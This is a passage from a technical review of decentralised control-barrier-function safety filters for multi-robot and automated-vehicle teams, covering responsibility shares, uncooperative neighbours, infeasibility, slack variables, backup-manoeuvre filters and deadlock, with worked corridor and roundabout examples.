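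Early barrier functions for swarms shared the responsibility equally. Wang and colleagues instead use $\rho_{ij} = b_i/(b_i+b_j)$ because, they argue, a robot with a higher acceleration limit is better at avoiding collisions and should get more of the permitted actions. Proportional shares also keep a robot with a low limit from having to do more than it can. Far from the boundary, $q_{ij}$ is positive and a robot's share of it is an allowance, but close to the boundary $q_{ij}$ turns negative and the share becomes a requirement to brake. Suppose robot 1 can brake at 0.8 metres per second squared and robot 2 at only 0.2. On the boundary of the braking-distance barrier, the pair must brake at 1 in total. Proportional shares require exactly the maximum from each robot, whereas equal shares require 0.5 from each, which is more than robot 2 can do. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier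 Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) uses complementary shares in the same way for robots of different types that take acceleration commands.

The shares can also depend on the situation. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give the larger share to the vehicle that is approaching the other:

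$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij} + \ell}{f_{ij} + f_{ji} + 2\ell} .$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is how far vehicle $j$ is ahead of vehicle $i$ along $i$'s heading, or zero if $j$ is behind. The offset $\ell$, one vehicle length in the tests, makes the shares equal when neither vehicle is ahead of the other. If one car's centre is 10 metres behind another's and $\ell = 4.6$ metres, the rear car's share is $14.6/19.2$, or 0.76. Equal shares would give half of the allowance to the front car, which is driving away and does not need it.

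### What the split costs

The two individual constraints together imply the joint one, but they also rule out some actions that it allows. Suppose robot 1 has a faster motor than before and proposes 1.4 metres per second while robot 2 stands still. The closing speed is 1.4, below the joint filter's limit of 1.5, so the filter leaves the action unchanged. An equal split reserves half of the allowance for robot 2, even though it isn't moving, and so cuts robot 1 to 0.75.

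The same thing happens when robot 2 backs out to let robot 1 through. If robot 2 retreats at 1 metre per second, the joint filter lets robot 1 follow at that speed however small the gap. Under an equal split, robot 1 may drive at only $h/2$ metres per second, so it falls behind until $h$ reaches 2 metres and the two speeds match.

A robot could hand over the part of its share that it does not need. In the first example, robot 2 would have to give up most of its half, leaving robot 1 with a share of at least 0.94. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019), which splits a constraint that must hold with a given probability, describes both fixing the shares in advance, which requires no communication about them, and letting neighbours exchange them, which allows closer cooperation. In either case, the split may be more cautious than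 the joint filter, and in extreme cases a robot's own constraints may have no solution.

Wang and colleagues simulated the centralised and decentralised filters with 20 robots that started on a circle and each swapped places with the robot opposite. The robots crossed the crowded centre without a collision under both filters, but they moved much more slowly near each other under the decentralised one, which splits the constraints among them. The last snapshot of the centralised run is from time step 1,000, and that of the decentralised run is from step 5,000. The robots in the decentralised run also had unequal controller gains, which may explain some of this difference.

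Their remedy is to let each robot relax its own constraint by multiplying $\alpha(h)$ by a factor $k \geq 1$. The robot's QP sets $k$ at every step, with a penalty for deviating from 1. The safe set stays forward invariant because $k\,\alpha(h)$ is still zero at the boundary. In the corridor, $k = 1.87$ would let robot 1 drive at 1.4 metres per second. In a simulation with two robots, the relaxed filter intervened for a total of 2.9 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the ordinary split. A filter that runs at intervals can relax the constraint less, because $k\,\alpha\,\Delta t$ must not exceed 1 in the corridor.

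Unequal shares can also help robots that block each other. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) is a safety filter for a planner that builds each trajectory by removing noise in many small steps. It adds a small bias to the shares so that two agents in a symmetric position do not both wait. The bias would not be enough in the corridor, where one robot has to reverse, because as long as $h$ is positive, a share limits how fast a robot may advance but never forces it to retreat.

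### Agents that do not cooperate

A split protects the pair only if both robots keep to their part. Suppose robot 2 drives at −1 metre per second whatever happens. The pair condition then leaves robot 1 at most $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ metres per second, but an equal split still allows it 0.75. If robot 1 uses its full allowance throughout, the gap changes at the rate

$$\dot h = -1 - \tfrac12 h ,$$

and $h$ reaches zero after about 1.1 seconds with robot 2 still coming at full speed. A filter that knew robot 2's velocity would require $u_1 \leq h - 1$. Robot 1 would slow down, stop when $h$ is 1 metre and then reverse, and $h$ would stay positive for as long as there was free corridor behind it.

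How early a robot must brake also depends on what it may assume about its neighbour. Garg and colleagues list three assumptions: the other agent avoids the collision, keeps its velocity, or actively gives chase. For robots that take acceleration commands, with limits $b_i$ and $b_j$, the rate at which robot $i$ can count on reducing the closing speed is $b_i + b_j$ in the first case, $b_i$ in the second and $b_i - b_j$ in the third. Suppose two robots are closing at 2 metres per second, each with a limit of 0.5 metres per second squared, and must stay at least 0.5 metres apart. If both cooperate, they must start braking when they are 2.5 metres apart. If one holds its velocity, the other must start at 4.5 metres. If one gives chase, the closing speed doesn't fall until the pursuer reaches its top speed, so a team of robots that all assumed pursuit would hardly be able to share a corridor.

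Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, therefore give each agent two kinds of barrier. They apply them to MADDPG, and say that theirs is the first MARL method with decentralised shields, by which they mean barrier filters. The cooperative barrier, for teammates, is the reciprocal form $1/h$ of the braking-distance function and counts on the braking of both agents. The non-cooperative barrier, for everything else, counts only on the agent's own:

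$$h_{\text{non}} = \sqrt{2\,b_i\,(d - D)} - c .$$

Each agent has to satisfy all its barriers at once.

Cai and colleagues motivate the second barrier with agents that don't cooperate, but they derive it with the other object's velocity and acceleration set to zero, so it covers walls and parked obstacles. Neither barrier is designed for a robot that keeps moving without avoiding others, because the cooperative barrier relies on that robot braking and the non-cooperative one assumes it is stationary. The moving-obstacle barrier of Wang and colleagues covers such a robot if its velocity is constant.

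The cooperative constraint also requires different information from a split. It limits the relative acceleration $a_i - a_j$, so agent $i$ can work out its own limit only if it knows $a_j$, as Cai and colleagues assume. Knowing $a_j$ lets agent $i$ brake harder if its neighbour fails to brake, although on the boundary the pair needs $b_i + b_j$ and agent $i$ can supply only $b_i$. A simulator can pass along an acceleration that it has already corrected, but real robots choose at the same moment, so each can observe only the other's previous action. In the velocity version, if both corridor robots are standing still at $h = 1.5$ metres, each calculates that it may use the whole allowance of 1.5 metres per second. Both set off at their top speed of 1, so they close at 2, which exceeds the allowance.

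### Bounds on what a neighbour will do

A robot can assume that a neighbour's velocity will fall within a predicted range, a compromise between trusting the neighbour completely and expecting the worst. Suppose robot 1 predicts that robot 2 will drive at −0.4 metres per second, give or take 0.3. A robust filter takes the worst value in the range, −0.7, and limits robot 1 to 0.8 metres per second. The constraint remains linear in robot 1's action, and the guarantee holds as long as robot 2 stays within the range. Cai and colleagues credit Cheng and colleagues (2020) with improving existing multi-agent barriers for cooperative, neutral and competitive agents by adding uncertainty bounds. Cheng and colleagues learn the uncertainty about other agents from data. If a neighbour behaves unlike anything in that data, its true velocity may lie outside the range, and the guarantee would then no longer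 hold.

Ravish and colleagues combine a robust margin with responsibility shares. Each agent evaluates its part of the constraint at a predicted joint state $\hat x$ and demands a little more than its share requires:

$$\nabla_i h(\hat x)\,u_i + \rho_{ij}\,\alpha(h(\hat x)) \geq m, \qquad m \geq \tfrac12\big(2L_\nabla u_{\max} + L_\alpha L_h\big)\,\varepsilon .$$

The neighbour's predicted state may be wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. This error changes $\alpha(h)$ by at most $L_\alpha L_h\,\varepsilon$, where $L_\alpha$ and $L_h$ bound how steeply $\alpha$ and $h$ can change. It also changes the gradient of $h$ by at most $L_\nabla\varepsilon$, and this change enters once for each agent's action, which gives the factor 2. Each agent's inequality allows for half of the total error, so adding the two inequalities implies the true pair constraint.

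In the corridor the gradient is constant and the other two constants are 1, so $m = \varepsilon/2$. If each robot may misjudge the other's position by up to 0.1 metres, the margin is 0.05 metres per second. In the worst case both robots overestimate $h$ as 1.6, and each limits itself to $0.8 - 0.05 = 0.75$ metres per second, which is the correct limit.

Ravish and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze with three random seeds. With four agents, the centralised filter had about 11 violations per episode and the decentralised one 45, compared with 43 and 74 in the matching runs without a filter. With eight agents, the filtered counts were 40 and 71. These figures are weak evidence about splitting pair constraints, because the count covers near misses with walls, wall crossings and leaving the maze, but not the distances between agents.

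### Why two halves can exceed the whole

In continuous time, splitting the constraint among robots loses no safety because, by the chain rule, $\dot h$ is a sum with one term per robot. A filter that limits the change in $h$ over a whole control period cannot rely on such a sum. Xu and colleagues point out that when both robots move, the change in their distance differs from the sum of the changes each would cause alone, and can be smaller.

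Put two velocity-controlled robots in an open hall, 1 metre apart, with a minimum separation of 0.5 metres. Let the discrete CBF condition have $\lambda = 1$, so the distance may fall by 0.5 metres in one step, or 0.25 metres per robot. Each robot checks its move against the place where the other one stands. Now each moves 0.4 metres forward and 0.45 metres sideways, both towards the same wall. Robot 1's new position is

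$$\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.45^2} = 0.75 \text{ metres}$$

from robot 2's old one, so robot 1 has used exactly its half, and the same is true of robot 2. But the two sideways moves cancel, and the robots end up 0.2 metres apart. On a straight line this cannot happen, which is why the corridor never showed the problem.

Xu and colleagues correct the split by measuring both moves along one direction that the vehicles choose beforehand. In the hall, this direction is the line joining the two robots. Each robot may advance at most 0.25 metres along the line, regardless of how far it moves sideways, so the robots stay at least 0.5 metres apart along it, and the actual distance between them is at least as large.

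Their vehicles are rectangles that turn, so the actual rule needs more geometry. The filter, a backup-horizon CBF, judges a state by what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. Each vehicle computes this braking prediction for itself and for each neighbour. At every future step $t$ of the prediction it finds the distance $\bar d_t$ between the two rectangles and the direction in which they are farthest apart. The pair may use up

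$$\eta_t = \bar d_t - \varepsilon_{\text{veh}} - (1-\lambda)\,B ,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{veh}}$ is the required clearance and $B$ is the smallest value of $\bar d_t - \varepsilon_{\text{veh}}$ along the prediction. If the vehicle now applies some other action and brakes from the next step on, its rectangle will end up elsewhere. None of the four corners may then lie more than $\rho_{ij}\,\eta_t$ closer to the neighbour, along the fixed direction, than the nearest corner did in the original prediction. Xu and colleagues call these limits corner budgets.

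Suppose the braking predictions are 3 metres apart at their closest step, the clearance is 0.1 metres and $\lambda = 0.5$. Then $B$ is 2.9 metres, and the pair has a budget of 1.45 metres at that step. With shares of 0.76 and 0.24, the approaching vehicle gets 1.10 metres and the other gets 0.35. At a step where the predictions are 5 metres apart, the budget is 3.45 metres. Corners on the far side of a rectangle may move as long as they stay behind the nearest corner, which leaves the vehicle free to steer.

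If both vehicles keep to their budgets, the gap along the fixed direction is at least $\bar d_t - \eta_t = \varepsilon_{\text{veh}} + (1-\lambda)B$, so the required clearance remains. The proof works for any shares that add up to 1. It also works one vehicle at a time, because braking always satisfies a vehicle's own constraints whatever the others do in that step. (If another vehicle breaks its part, however, the joint guarantee is gone, as with any split.)

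To test the repair, Xu and colleagues took ten policies that collide often and ran them with different filters on a simulated roundabout and a simulated intersection, with 60 one-minute runs per filter. With a half split in place of the corner budgets, the traffic left the certified set in 4 of the 60 runs, reaching states where braking no longer guaranteed the clearances, but no collision followed. With corner budgets, the traffic stayed in the certified set in all 60 runs. In these runs, the corner budgets therefore preserved the guarantee but did not reduce the number of collisions.

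The same tests suggest that decentralising the filter can reduce performance much less than the circle experiment implied. About 1.20 vehicles per second reached their exits with the decentralised filter and 1.21 with the centralised one. In a separate test on the roundabout, the vehicles' mean speed with the decentralised filter was within 1% of that with the centralised filter for up to 20 vehicles, and at most 5% lower for up to 50.

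### What each agent has to know

The filters buy their independence from a central computer with different kinds of information.

| Filter | What an agent senses or knows | What it exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised QP | Its own state and proposed action | Sends both to the centre and receives a corrected action |
| Proportional shares, Wang and colleagues | Relative position and velocity of neighbours, all acceleration limits | Nothing, if the limits are known beforehand |
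| Hybrid split, Wang and colleagues | The same measurements, its own velocity and its own limit | Nothing |
| Cooperative barrier, Cai and colleagues | Position, velocity and acceleration of nearby agents | The accelerations, unless it can measure them |
| Robust shares, Ravish and colleagues | A bound on the error in predicted neighbour states | One to three rounds of messages per denoising step, with many such steps per plan |
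| Corner budgets, Xu and colleagues | The map, and the size and limits of every nearby vehicle | One broadcast of state and route per control step |

The hybrid split comes from Wang and colleagues' 2016 paper on mixed teams, which compares three ways of dividing the constraint. Two of them require each neighbour's acceleration limit, which a simple robot can obtain only by recognising the neighbour or communicating with it. The third also uses that limit, but separates the terms in its formula so that a robot can estimate it from local measurements and update the estimate while driving. Wang and colleagues tried the approach on one Magellan Pro and three smaller Khepera III robots.

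Garg and colleagues would call a filter decentralised only if its agents do not communicate, and distributed if neighbours exchange messages. Researchers use both words loosely. For example, Xu and colleagues describe a filter as fully decentralised even though it depends on a broadcast at every step.

Shares based on fixed acceleration limits always add up to 1 once both robots know the limits. Shares based on positions may not if messages arrive late or not at all, because both robots must use the same positions. If one robot computes a share of 0.76 from fresh data and the other computes 0.5 from an old message, their shares add up to 1.26 times the budget. The proof by Xu and colleagues excludes this case by assuming reliable, delay-free communication.

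The margin of Ravish and colleagues can account for a bounded delay. At a top speed of 1 metre per second, a position that is 0.1 seconds old is wrong by at most 0.1 metres, which is the $\varepsilon$ in the corridor calculation. Each further lost message adds another step of movement, so the margin has to grow until the next message arrives, and no fixed margin covers an outage of unlimited length. Neither team reports a test with delayed or missing messages, and Garg and colleagues list communication problems among the open challenges for safe multi-robot control. An equal split with onboard sensing needs no messages, but it slows a robot to 0.75 metres per second when 1.4 would have been safe.

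## What happens when no action satisfies the constraints

Every guarantee so far depends on the filter finding an action that satisfies its constraints. Sometimes no such action exists, because the agents can't brake hard enough or because the constraints for two neighbours require opposite actions. A filter is recursively feasible if having a solution now guarantees that it will have one at every later step. Even then, the agents can deadlock. The filter finds a safe action at every step, but that action is to stand still, so no agent reaches its goal.

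### Brakes that are too weak

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a parked one and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs $10^2/(2\cdot 6) = 8.3$ metres to stop. Its filter runs every 0.1 seconds and applies the discrete CBF condition with $\lambda = 0.2$, which lets $h$, the gap beyond the required clearance, shrink by at most a fifth per step. The car covers 1 metre per step, so the filter doesn't require braking until $h$ falls to 5 metres, which is too late to stop without breaching the clearance.

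The filter still has a solution when 4.9 metres are left. The car may then drive at 9.8 metres per second, and braking at 2 metres per second squared during the previous step is enough to reach that speed. One step later, the gap is 3.92 metres and the permitted speed is 7.84 metres per second. Slowing to that speed would require braking at nearly 20 metres per second squared, more than the car can manage, so the QP has no solution. Even if the car brakes fully from 4.9 metres on, it is still moving at about 6 metres per second when the gap reaches zero.

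Xu and colleagues call such one-step conditions myopic. These conditions share a flaw with the high-order CBF, which is that the speed they permit is proportional to the gap. A smaller $\lambda$ helps. At $\lambda = 0.06$, the condition never requires this car to brake at more than 6 metres per second squared, but the car has to start slowing 16.7 metres away, twice its stopping distance.

The braking-distance barrier of Wang and colleagues avoids this trade-off for two robots on a line because it includes the stopping distance. There is no similarly simple formula for cars that steer between lane boundaries. According to Xu and colleagues, no general method yields a valid CBF when actions are limited, so in practice many filters use candidate CBFs, which have not been proven valid.

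### Constraints that conflict

A filter can also fail when every pair's barrier function is valid. For example, suppose three robots in the corridor all face right, with an acceleration limit of 0.5 metres per second squared and a minimum separation of 0.5 metres. The rear robot drives at 1 metre per second, the middle one at 0.5, and the front one stands still. Neighbours are 0.625 metres apart, which puts each pair exactly on the boundary of its braking-distance barrier. The rear pair stays safe only if the rear robot brakes fully and the middle one accelerates fully, but the front pair stays safe only if the middle robot brakes fully and the front one accelerates fully.

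The middle robot can't keep a safe distance from both outer robots, and a better filter would not help. Even if the outer robots do all they can, they end up 0.75 metres apart, and the middle robot needs 0.5 metres on each side. The robots were already bound to break the collision rule, although each of the three pairs, taken alone, was still safe.

Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) study the same problem for air taxis in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*. States like this one lie in what is known as a leaky corner, which means they are in the safe set of every pair but not in that of the whole team. In their example, two air taxis on conflicting courses avoid each other. When a third approaches, all three take evasive action but still come too close, although every pair started inside its safe set.

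One could compute the safe set of all three together, but the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. For one pair, with five variables, it took Choi and colleagues up to an hour on a graphics processor. Computing the set for every possible combination of agents is infeasible, and they describe finding the leaky corners without such a computation as an open problem.

### What slack variables give up

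A common way to keep the QP solvable is to add a slack variable $\delta$, which relaxes the condition at a price:

$$\dot h(x,u) + \alpha h(x) + \delta \geq 0, \qquad \text{with a penalty } \tfrac12 p\,\delta^2 \text{ in the cost.}$$

The filter now always returns an action, but $h$ may become negative. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, work out by how much. If the slack never exceeds $\delta_m$, the proof of forward invariance gives

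$$h(x(t)) + \frac{\delta_m}{\alpha} \geq e^{-\alpha t}\Big(h(x(0)) + \frac{\delta_m}{\alpha}\Big),$$

so $h$ can fall to $-\delta_m/\alpha$. For velocity-controlled robots in the corridor with $\alpha = 1$ per second, a slack of up to 0.1 metres per second lets them come 0.1 metres too close. Rostomyan and colleagues make up for this by giving the filter a larger safety margin than the robots really need. The designer must first find $\delta_m$ over all states in which the robots operate, and the extra margin costs space.

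A heavier penalty can't bring the slack down to zero. They prove that

$$\delta_r \leq \delta_m \leq \sqrt{\delta_r^2 + \frac{2M}{p}},$$

where $\delta_r$ is the largest slack that remains necessary when all robots brake as hard as they can, and $M$ is a constant that depends on the cost function. Raising $p$ removes only the second term. In the car example, full braking at 4.9 metres brings the speed down to 9.2 metres per second instead of the required 7.84. The gap then shrinks by about 0.14 metres more than the condition allows in the following step, whatever the penalty.

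Slack variables resolve a conflict between constraints by spreading the violation across them. If each neighbouring pair in the three-robot example has its own slack variable with the same quadratic penalty, the optimal solution splits the violation equally between the two pairs. The middle robot keeps its speed, and both gaps shrink to 0.375 metres.

### Checking that a backup policy still works

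A filter can avoid both problems by permitting an action only if a known safe manoeuvre would still work afterwards. Model predictive shielding does this for a single robot by simulating the manoeuvre at every step. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) extends it to teams. The manoeuvre there is to brake as hard as possible and then stay put. A state is recoverable if, in simulation, every agent stops this way without hitting an obstacle or another agent.

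The simplest extension treats the team as one large robot, so all agents brake as soon as one is in danger. MAMPS decides for each agent separately. It first simulates one step in which all agents follow their learned policies, followed by braking. Any agent that can't stop safely in this simulation switches to braking immediately, and the filter simulates again, because the switch may endanger another agent. In an example with three agents, the middle one is about to hit an obstacle. Once it brakes, the agent on the right would run into it, so the right agent must brake too, while the agent on the left keeps following its learned policy.

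The search ends when every agent is recoverable. If a round fails and no further agent switches to its backup policy, all agents brake. Every other failed round switches at least one agent, so ten agents need at most eleven rounds, compared with 1,024 possible combinations of learned and backup policies. The search doesn't always find the combination that lets the most agents keep their learned policy.

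Zhang and colleagues prove safety by induction. If the current state is recoverable and all agents brake, the next state is also recoverable because it lies on the manoeuvre that the filter has already simulated. A safe action therefore always exists, and the algorithm applies only actions it has checked. The proof requires a deterministic model that matches the real motion, and the algorithm needs the state and policy of every agent in one place.

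Zhang and colleagues tested MAMPS in simulation with three or four agents, three or four obstacles and policies trained with MADDPG, over 500 episodes. With four agents and four obstacles, the unfiltered agents stayed safe less than half the time, even though their training reward had included a collision penalty. With either version of the filter, no agent broke the safety rule in any episode. Agents using MAMPS reached substantially more goals than those using the version in which all agents brake, often by a factor of about ten. Teams of three using MAMPS reached nearly as many goals as unfiltered teams, but teams of four reached far fewer. This comparison favours the unfiltered agents, because they could collide and still be counted as reaching a goal. Zhang and colleagues think that agents in the larger team meet more often, so they brake more often and fail to reach their goals.

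### A barrier condition on the whole braking manoeuvre

Under model predictive shielding, a car may jump from its nominal action to full braking. The backup-horizon CBF of Xu and colleagues uses the same kind of simulation but changes the action only as much as necessary.

Let $h_e$ be the margin of safety constraint $e$, which is the distance between two vehicles, or between a vehicle and a lane boundary, minus the required clearance. Let $\bar\xi_{k+t|k}$ be the positions and headings predicted for $t$ steps ahead if every vehicle brakes fully along its route from step $k$ on. The backup value is the smallest margin along this prediction,

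$$B_e(x_k) = \min_{1 \leq t \leq N} h_e\big(\bar\xi_{k+t|k}\big),$$

and the filter requires

$$B_e(x_{k+1}) \geq (1-\lambda)\,B_e(x_k) \quad \text{for every constraint } e .$$

The prediction horizon $N$ is long enough for every vehicle to stop. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second that slows by 0.6 metres per second each step needs 17 steps, and Xu and colleagues add two more. No vehicle moves after that, so the finite prediction covers all future time.

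For the car approaching a parked one, the backup value is the gap minus the stopping distance of 8.3 metres. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the car can keep its speed until the backup value falls to 5 metres, at a gap of 13.3 metres. The filter then requires gentle braking, about 0.6 metres per second squared at a gap of 12.8 metres. With $\lambda = 1$, it would not require braking until the gap was 9.3 metres, and would then require full braking, the same limit that model predictive shielding sets.

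The feasibility theorem concerns the certified set, which contains the states that are safe now and have $B_e \geq 0$ for every constraint. From any such state, full braking by all vehicles satisfies every condition. The proof is short: after one step of braking, the vehicles are one step further along the manoeuvre already predicted. The new minimum covers only poses that the old one covered, so

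$$B_e(x_{k+1}) \geq B_e(x_k) \geq (1-\lambda)\,B_e(x_k),$$

where the last step uses $B_e(x_k) \geq 0$. Any action that meets the conditions leads to another certified state, from which braking is again permitted. Every $B_e$ is therefore a valid CBF under the vehicles' limits, and the filter is recursively feasible. The decentralised filter has the same property thanks to the corner budgets.

The theorem also rules out conflicts between constraints within the certified set, because a single manoeuvre satisfies all of them at once. The three-robot state above is outside that set, and a team that starts inside never reaches it. But the filter excludes some states from which the robots could avoid a collision with a different manoeuvre. For the rear and middle robots alone, the braking-distance barrier permits a separation of 0.625 metres because the middle robot can speed up. If both robots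 may only brake, they need 1.25 metres.

The construction resembles the evasive-manoeuvre recipe of Ames and colleagues, but it avoids differentiating the smallest margin. Xu and colleagues instead constrain every predicted pose separately and approximate these constraints linearly. Their QP uses slack variables only to find a candidate action. The filter then tests the candidate against the exact conditions, without slack, and repairs it up to three times if it fails. If it still fails, the filter brakes, which always passes the test.

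The guarantee holds only at the sampling instants, and only if the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts. They must start in the certified set, and a vehicle that enters later must not take the traffic out of that set. All vehicles must cooperate and share their states, routes and parameters over a reliable link without delay. The theorem would not cover pedestrians or cars driven by humans.

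### Results in simulated traffic

The 60 runs described earlier had 16 vehicles on the roundabout or 12 at the intersection. Xu and colleagues tested several other filters in the same runs and tuned each filter's parameters.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | 0.87 |
| One-step, simplified lane limits | 1.22 | 60 | 0.75 |
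| One-step, exact shapes and corner budgets | 0.61 | 60 | 0.91 |
| One-step, vehicles as discs towards each other | 0.47 | 60 | 1.04 |
| One-step, smoothed distance between polygons | 0.38 | 60 | 0.91 |
| One-step, exact distance between convex shapes | 0.25 | 60 | 1.12 |
| Backup CBF with fixed horizon and equal split | 0 | 14 | 1.19 |
| Backup-horizon condition with equal split | 0 | 4 | 1.21 |
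| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Backup-horizon CBF with corner budgets | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which the QP was infeasible. Infeasibility was common in this traffic, where these filters needed slack in 18 to 59% of all steps. With exact vehicle shapes and the one-step condition, vehicles collided 0.61 times per kilometre. A variant with rounded, slightly oversized shapes and the backup horizon, which looks ahead to standstill, had no collisions, so the horizon mattered more than the exact shapes.

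More vehicles reached their exits with every backup-based filter than without a filter, because a vehicle that collided had to start again on a new route. Model predictive shielding was as safe as the backup-horizon CBF and nearly as fast, although it used the braking manoeuvre far more often.

The theorem predicts the zeros for the backup-horizon CBF, since the simulator moved the vehicles according to the filter's own model and delivered every message. The zeros confirm that the implementation works, and the throughput figures show that the vehicles kept moving. When the two equal-split variants left the certified set, the backup value fell as low as −1.21 metres, and the vehicles may have avoided crashing only by luck.

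Xu and colleagues also replayed real traffic from a drone recording of 1,264 human-driven cars and vans covering over 115 kilometres on the German roundabout. They replaced each vehicle with a simulated one that entered at the same time and speed and followed the same route. The simulated vehicles used policies that were trained further with the filter running. None collided or touched a lane boundary, and the traffic stayed in the certified set throughout.

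The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and the share of vehicles that stopped before entering the ring fell from 13.8% to 2.0%. Most of the gain came from entering smaller gaps. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car that was 3.9 seconds away, and simulated drivers had the same chance when the car was 1.4 seconds away. The filter does not account for right of way, and in one scenario a circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second to let another in.

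The ride was also much rougher, with a median jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 3.66 metres per second cubed, against 0.94 for the human drivers, because neither the reward nor the filter penalised jerk. The travel-time comparison is slightly unfair to the humans, who did not know where the other cars were going. The recordings also contained no pedestrians or cyclists.

### Vehicles that cannot stop

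Choi and colleagues model air taxis that fly on their wings. These vehicles turn slowly, can hardly brake and must fly at 60 knots or more, so they have no simple manoeuvre that satisfies all constraints at once. Choi and colleagues divide the problem into layers. A learned policy keeps agents out of situations in which constraints may conflict, and a filter handles the most urgent neighbour.

The filter comes from reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a system can still avoid danger. For agents $i$ and $j$ with relative state $s_{ij}$, the value function is

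$$V(s_{ij}) = \max_{a_i,\,a_j}\ \min_{t \geq 0}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(s_{ij}(t)\big),$$

their closest approach if both do their best to avoid each other. The pair is safe if $V$ is at least the required distance $r$, so $V - r$ serves as the barrier function. A second value function, $V_{\text{worst}}$, gives the closest approach if agent $j$ does its worst and agent $i$ its best.

Choi and colleagues prove that agent $i$ can avoid all its neighbours if $V \geq r$ for each of them and $V_{\text{worst}} < r$ for at most one. Agent $i$ coordinates with that one neighbour, and the others are far enough away to stay clear whatever agent $i$ does. They use $V_{\text{worst}}$ to derive a conflict radius, beyond which a neighbour poses no threat even in the worst case. The radius is 1 metre for small drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart, and about 1.4 kilometres for air taxis that must stay 0.67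 kilometres apart.

The filter selects the neighbour with the smallest $V - r$ and solves a quadratic program (QP) for that pair, ignoring all other agents. Both agents are supposed to solve the same QP and carry out their own part, so each must know the other's nominal action. Because the filter can handle only one neighbour, training penalises an agent when two or more neighbours are inside its conflict radius and approaching, but not when only one is. Training starts without the filter, and the required distance then grows from zero to its full value, so that the agents first learn to reach their goals.

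The formal guarantee covers only pairs of agents. The theorem is stated from one agent's viewpoint and allows for conflicts among that agent's neighbours. Agent $j$ may also be avoiding a third agent when agent $i$ relies on its help. The learned policy makes such cases rarer but can't rule them out.

In simulation, Choi and colleagues used policies trained with four drones to guide eight, lined up in two rows. They recorded no near collisions, meaning distances below the required minimum, over 25 episodes. Near collisions made up 8.8% of the recorded data with an exponential CBF, a filter that does not account for limits on the action, and 9.1% with DG-PPO, which learns its barrier function without a model of the motion. In a single recorded comparison in the laboratory, three small drones finished their course in 12.95 seconds with a policy trained with the filter and 25.29 seconds with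 one trained without it. The second flight took longer because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using, and that drone had to come round again.

The air-taxi results are more mixed. When eight routes merged into one corridor towards San Francisco, the mean travel time was 451 seconds, compared with 676 for a policy trained without safety measures, and near collisions fell from 0.055% to 0.021% of the recorded data. When two corridors with 16 vehicles crossed, travel time fell from 987 to 661 seconds, but near collisions hardly changed, at 0.056% compared with 0.058%. The remaining near collisions are consistent with the theorem, which does not guarantee separation when several vehicles meet at once.

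### Deadlock

In the earlier corridor example, the robots deadlocked when both policies kept outputting full speed. At the minimum distance, the filter corrects robot 1's velocity by −1 metre per second and robot 2's by +1, which exactly cancels their nominal actions and stops both robots.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, describe deadlock in general as an equilibrium of forces. For robots that take velocity commands, the solution of the joint QP has the form

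$$u_i^\ast = u_{\text{nom},i} + \sum_j \mu_{ij}\,n_{ij}, \qquad \mu_{ij} \geq 0,$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the direction from robot $j$ to robot $i$ and $\mu_{ij}$ is positive only if the constraint of that pair is active. One can read the nominal velocity as a pull towards the goal and the other terms as pushes from neighbours. In deadlock they add up to zero for every robot. Grover and colleagues prove that deadlock states exist and lie on the boundary of the safe set, so the robots stall exactly where moving on would break the safety rule.

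In an analysis by Jankovic and colleagues, cited by Rostomyan and colleagues, the deadlock of two robots without action limits in an open plane is an unstable equilibrium, so a small disturbance can separate them. In the corridor, however, robots have no room to step aside. Adding robots also increases the number of possible arrangements, and Grover and colleagues find that the complexity of analyzing deadlocks grows roughly exponentially with team size.

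They also give a decentralised algorithm that provably leads the robots out of deadlock and on to their goals. They tested it in simulation with two and three robots, and on small wheeled Khepera-IV robots. A follow-up, *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), identifies controller settings, starting positions and goals that always end in deadlock, so a designer can avoid some of them. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator of when a decentralised controller needs to resolve a deadlock.

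Recursive feasibility does not prevent deadlock, because standing still satisfies every constraint of a backup-based filter. Suppose all agents under model predictive shielding are at rest and their policies output unsafe actions. The filter keeps the agents at rest, so the state does not change. If the policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, they will output the same actions at every later step, and the agents will never move.

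Rostomyan and colleagues prevent deadlock through the cost function of the QP. Their robots drive along straight corridors that cross, and at most one may be inside the crossing zone, whose size depends on the robots' stopping distances. A yielding matrix $Q$ sets out who should give way to whom. For two robots it adds the terms

$$(q_{12} + q_{21})\,u_1 u_2 + u_m\,(q_{12} - q_{21})(u_1 - u_2)$$

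to the cost, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are accelerations and $u_m < 0$ is the strongest braking. If $q_{12}$ is smaller than $q_{21}$, the second term favours a lower acceleration for robot 1, which then tends to yield. This is a preference and not a fixed order.

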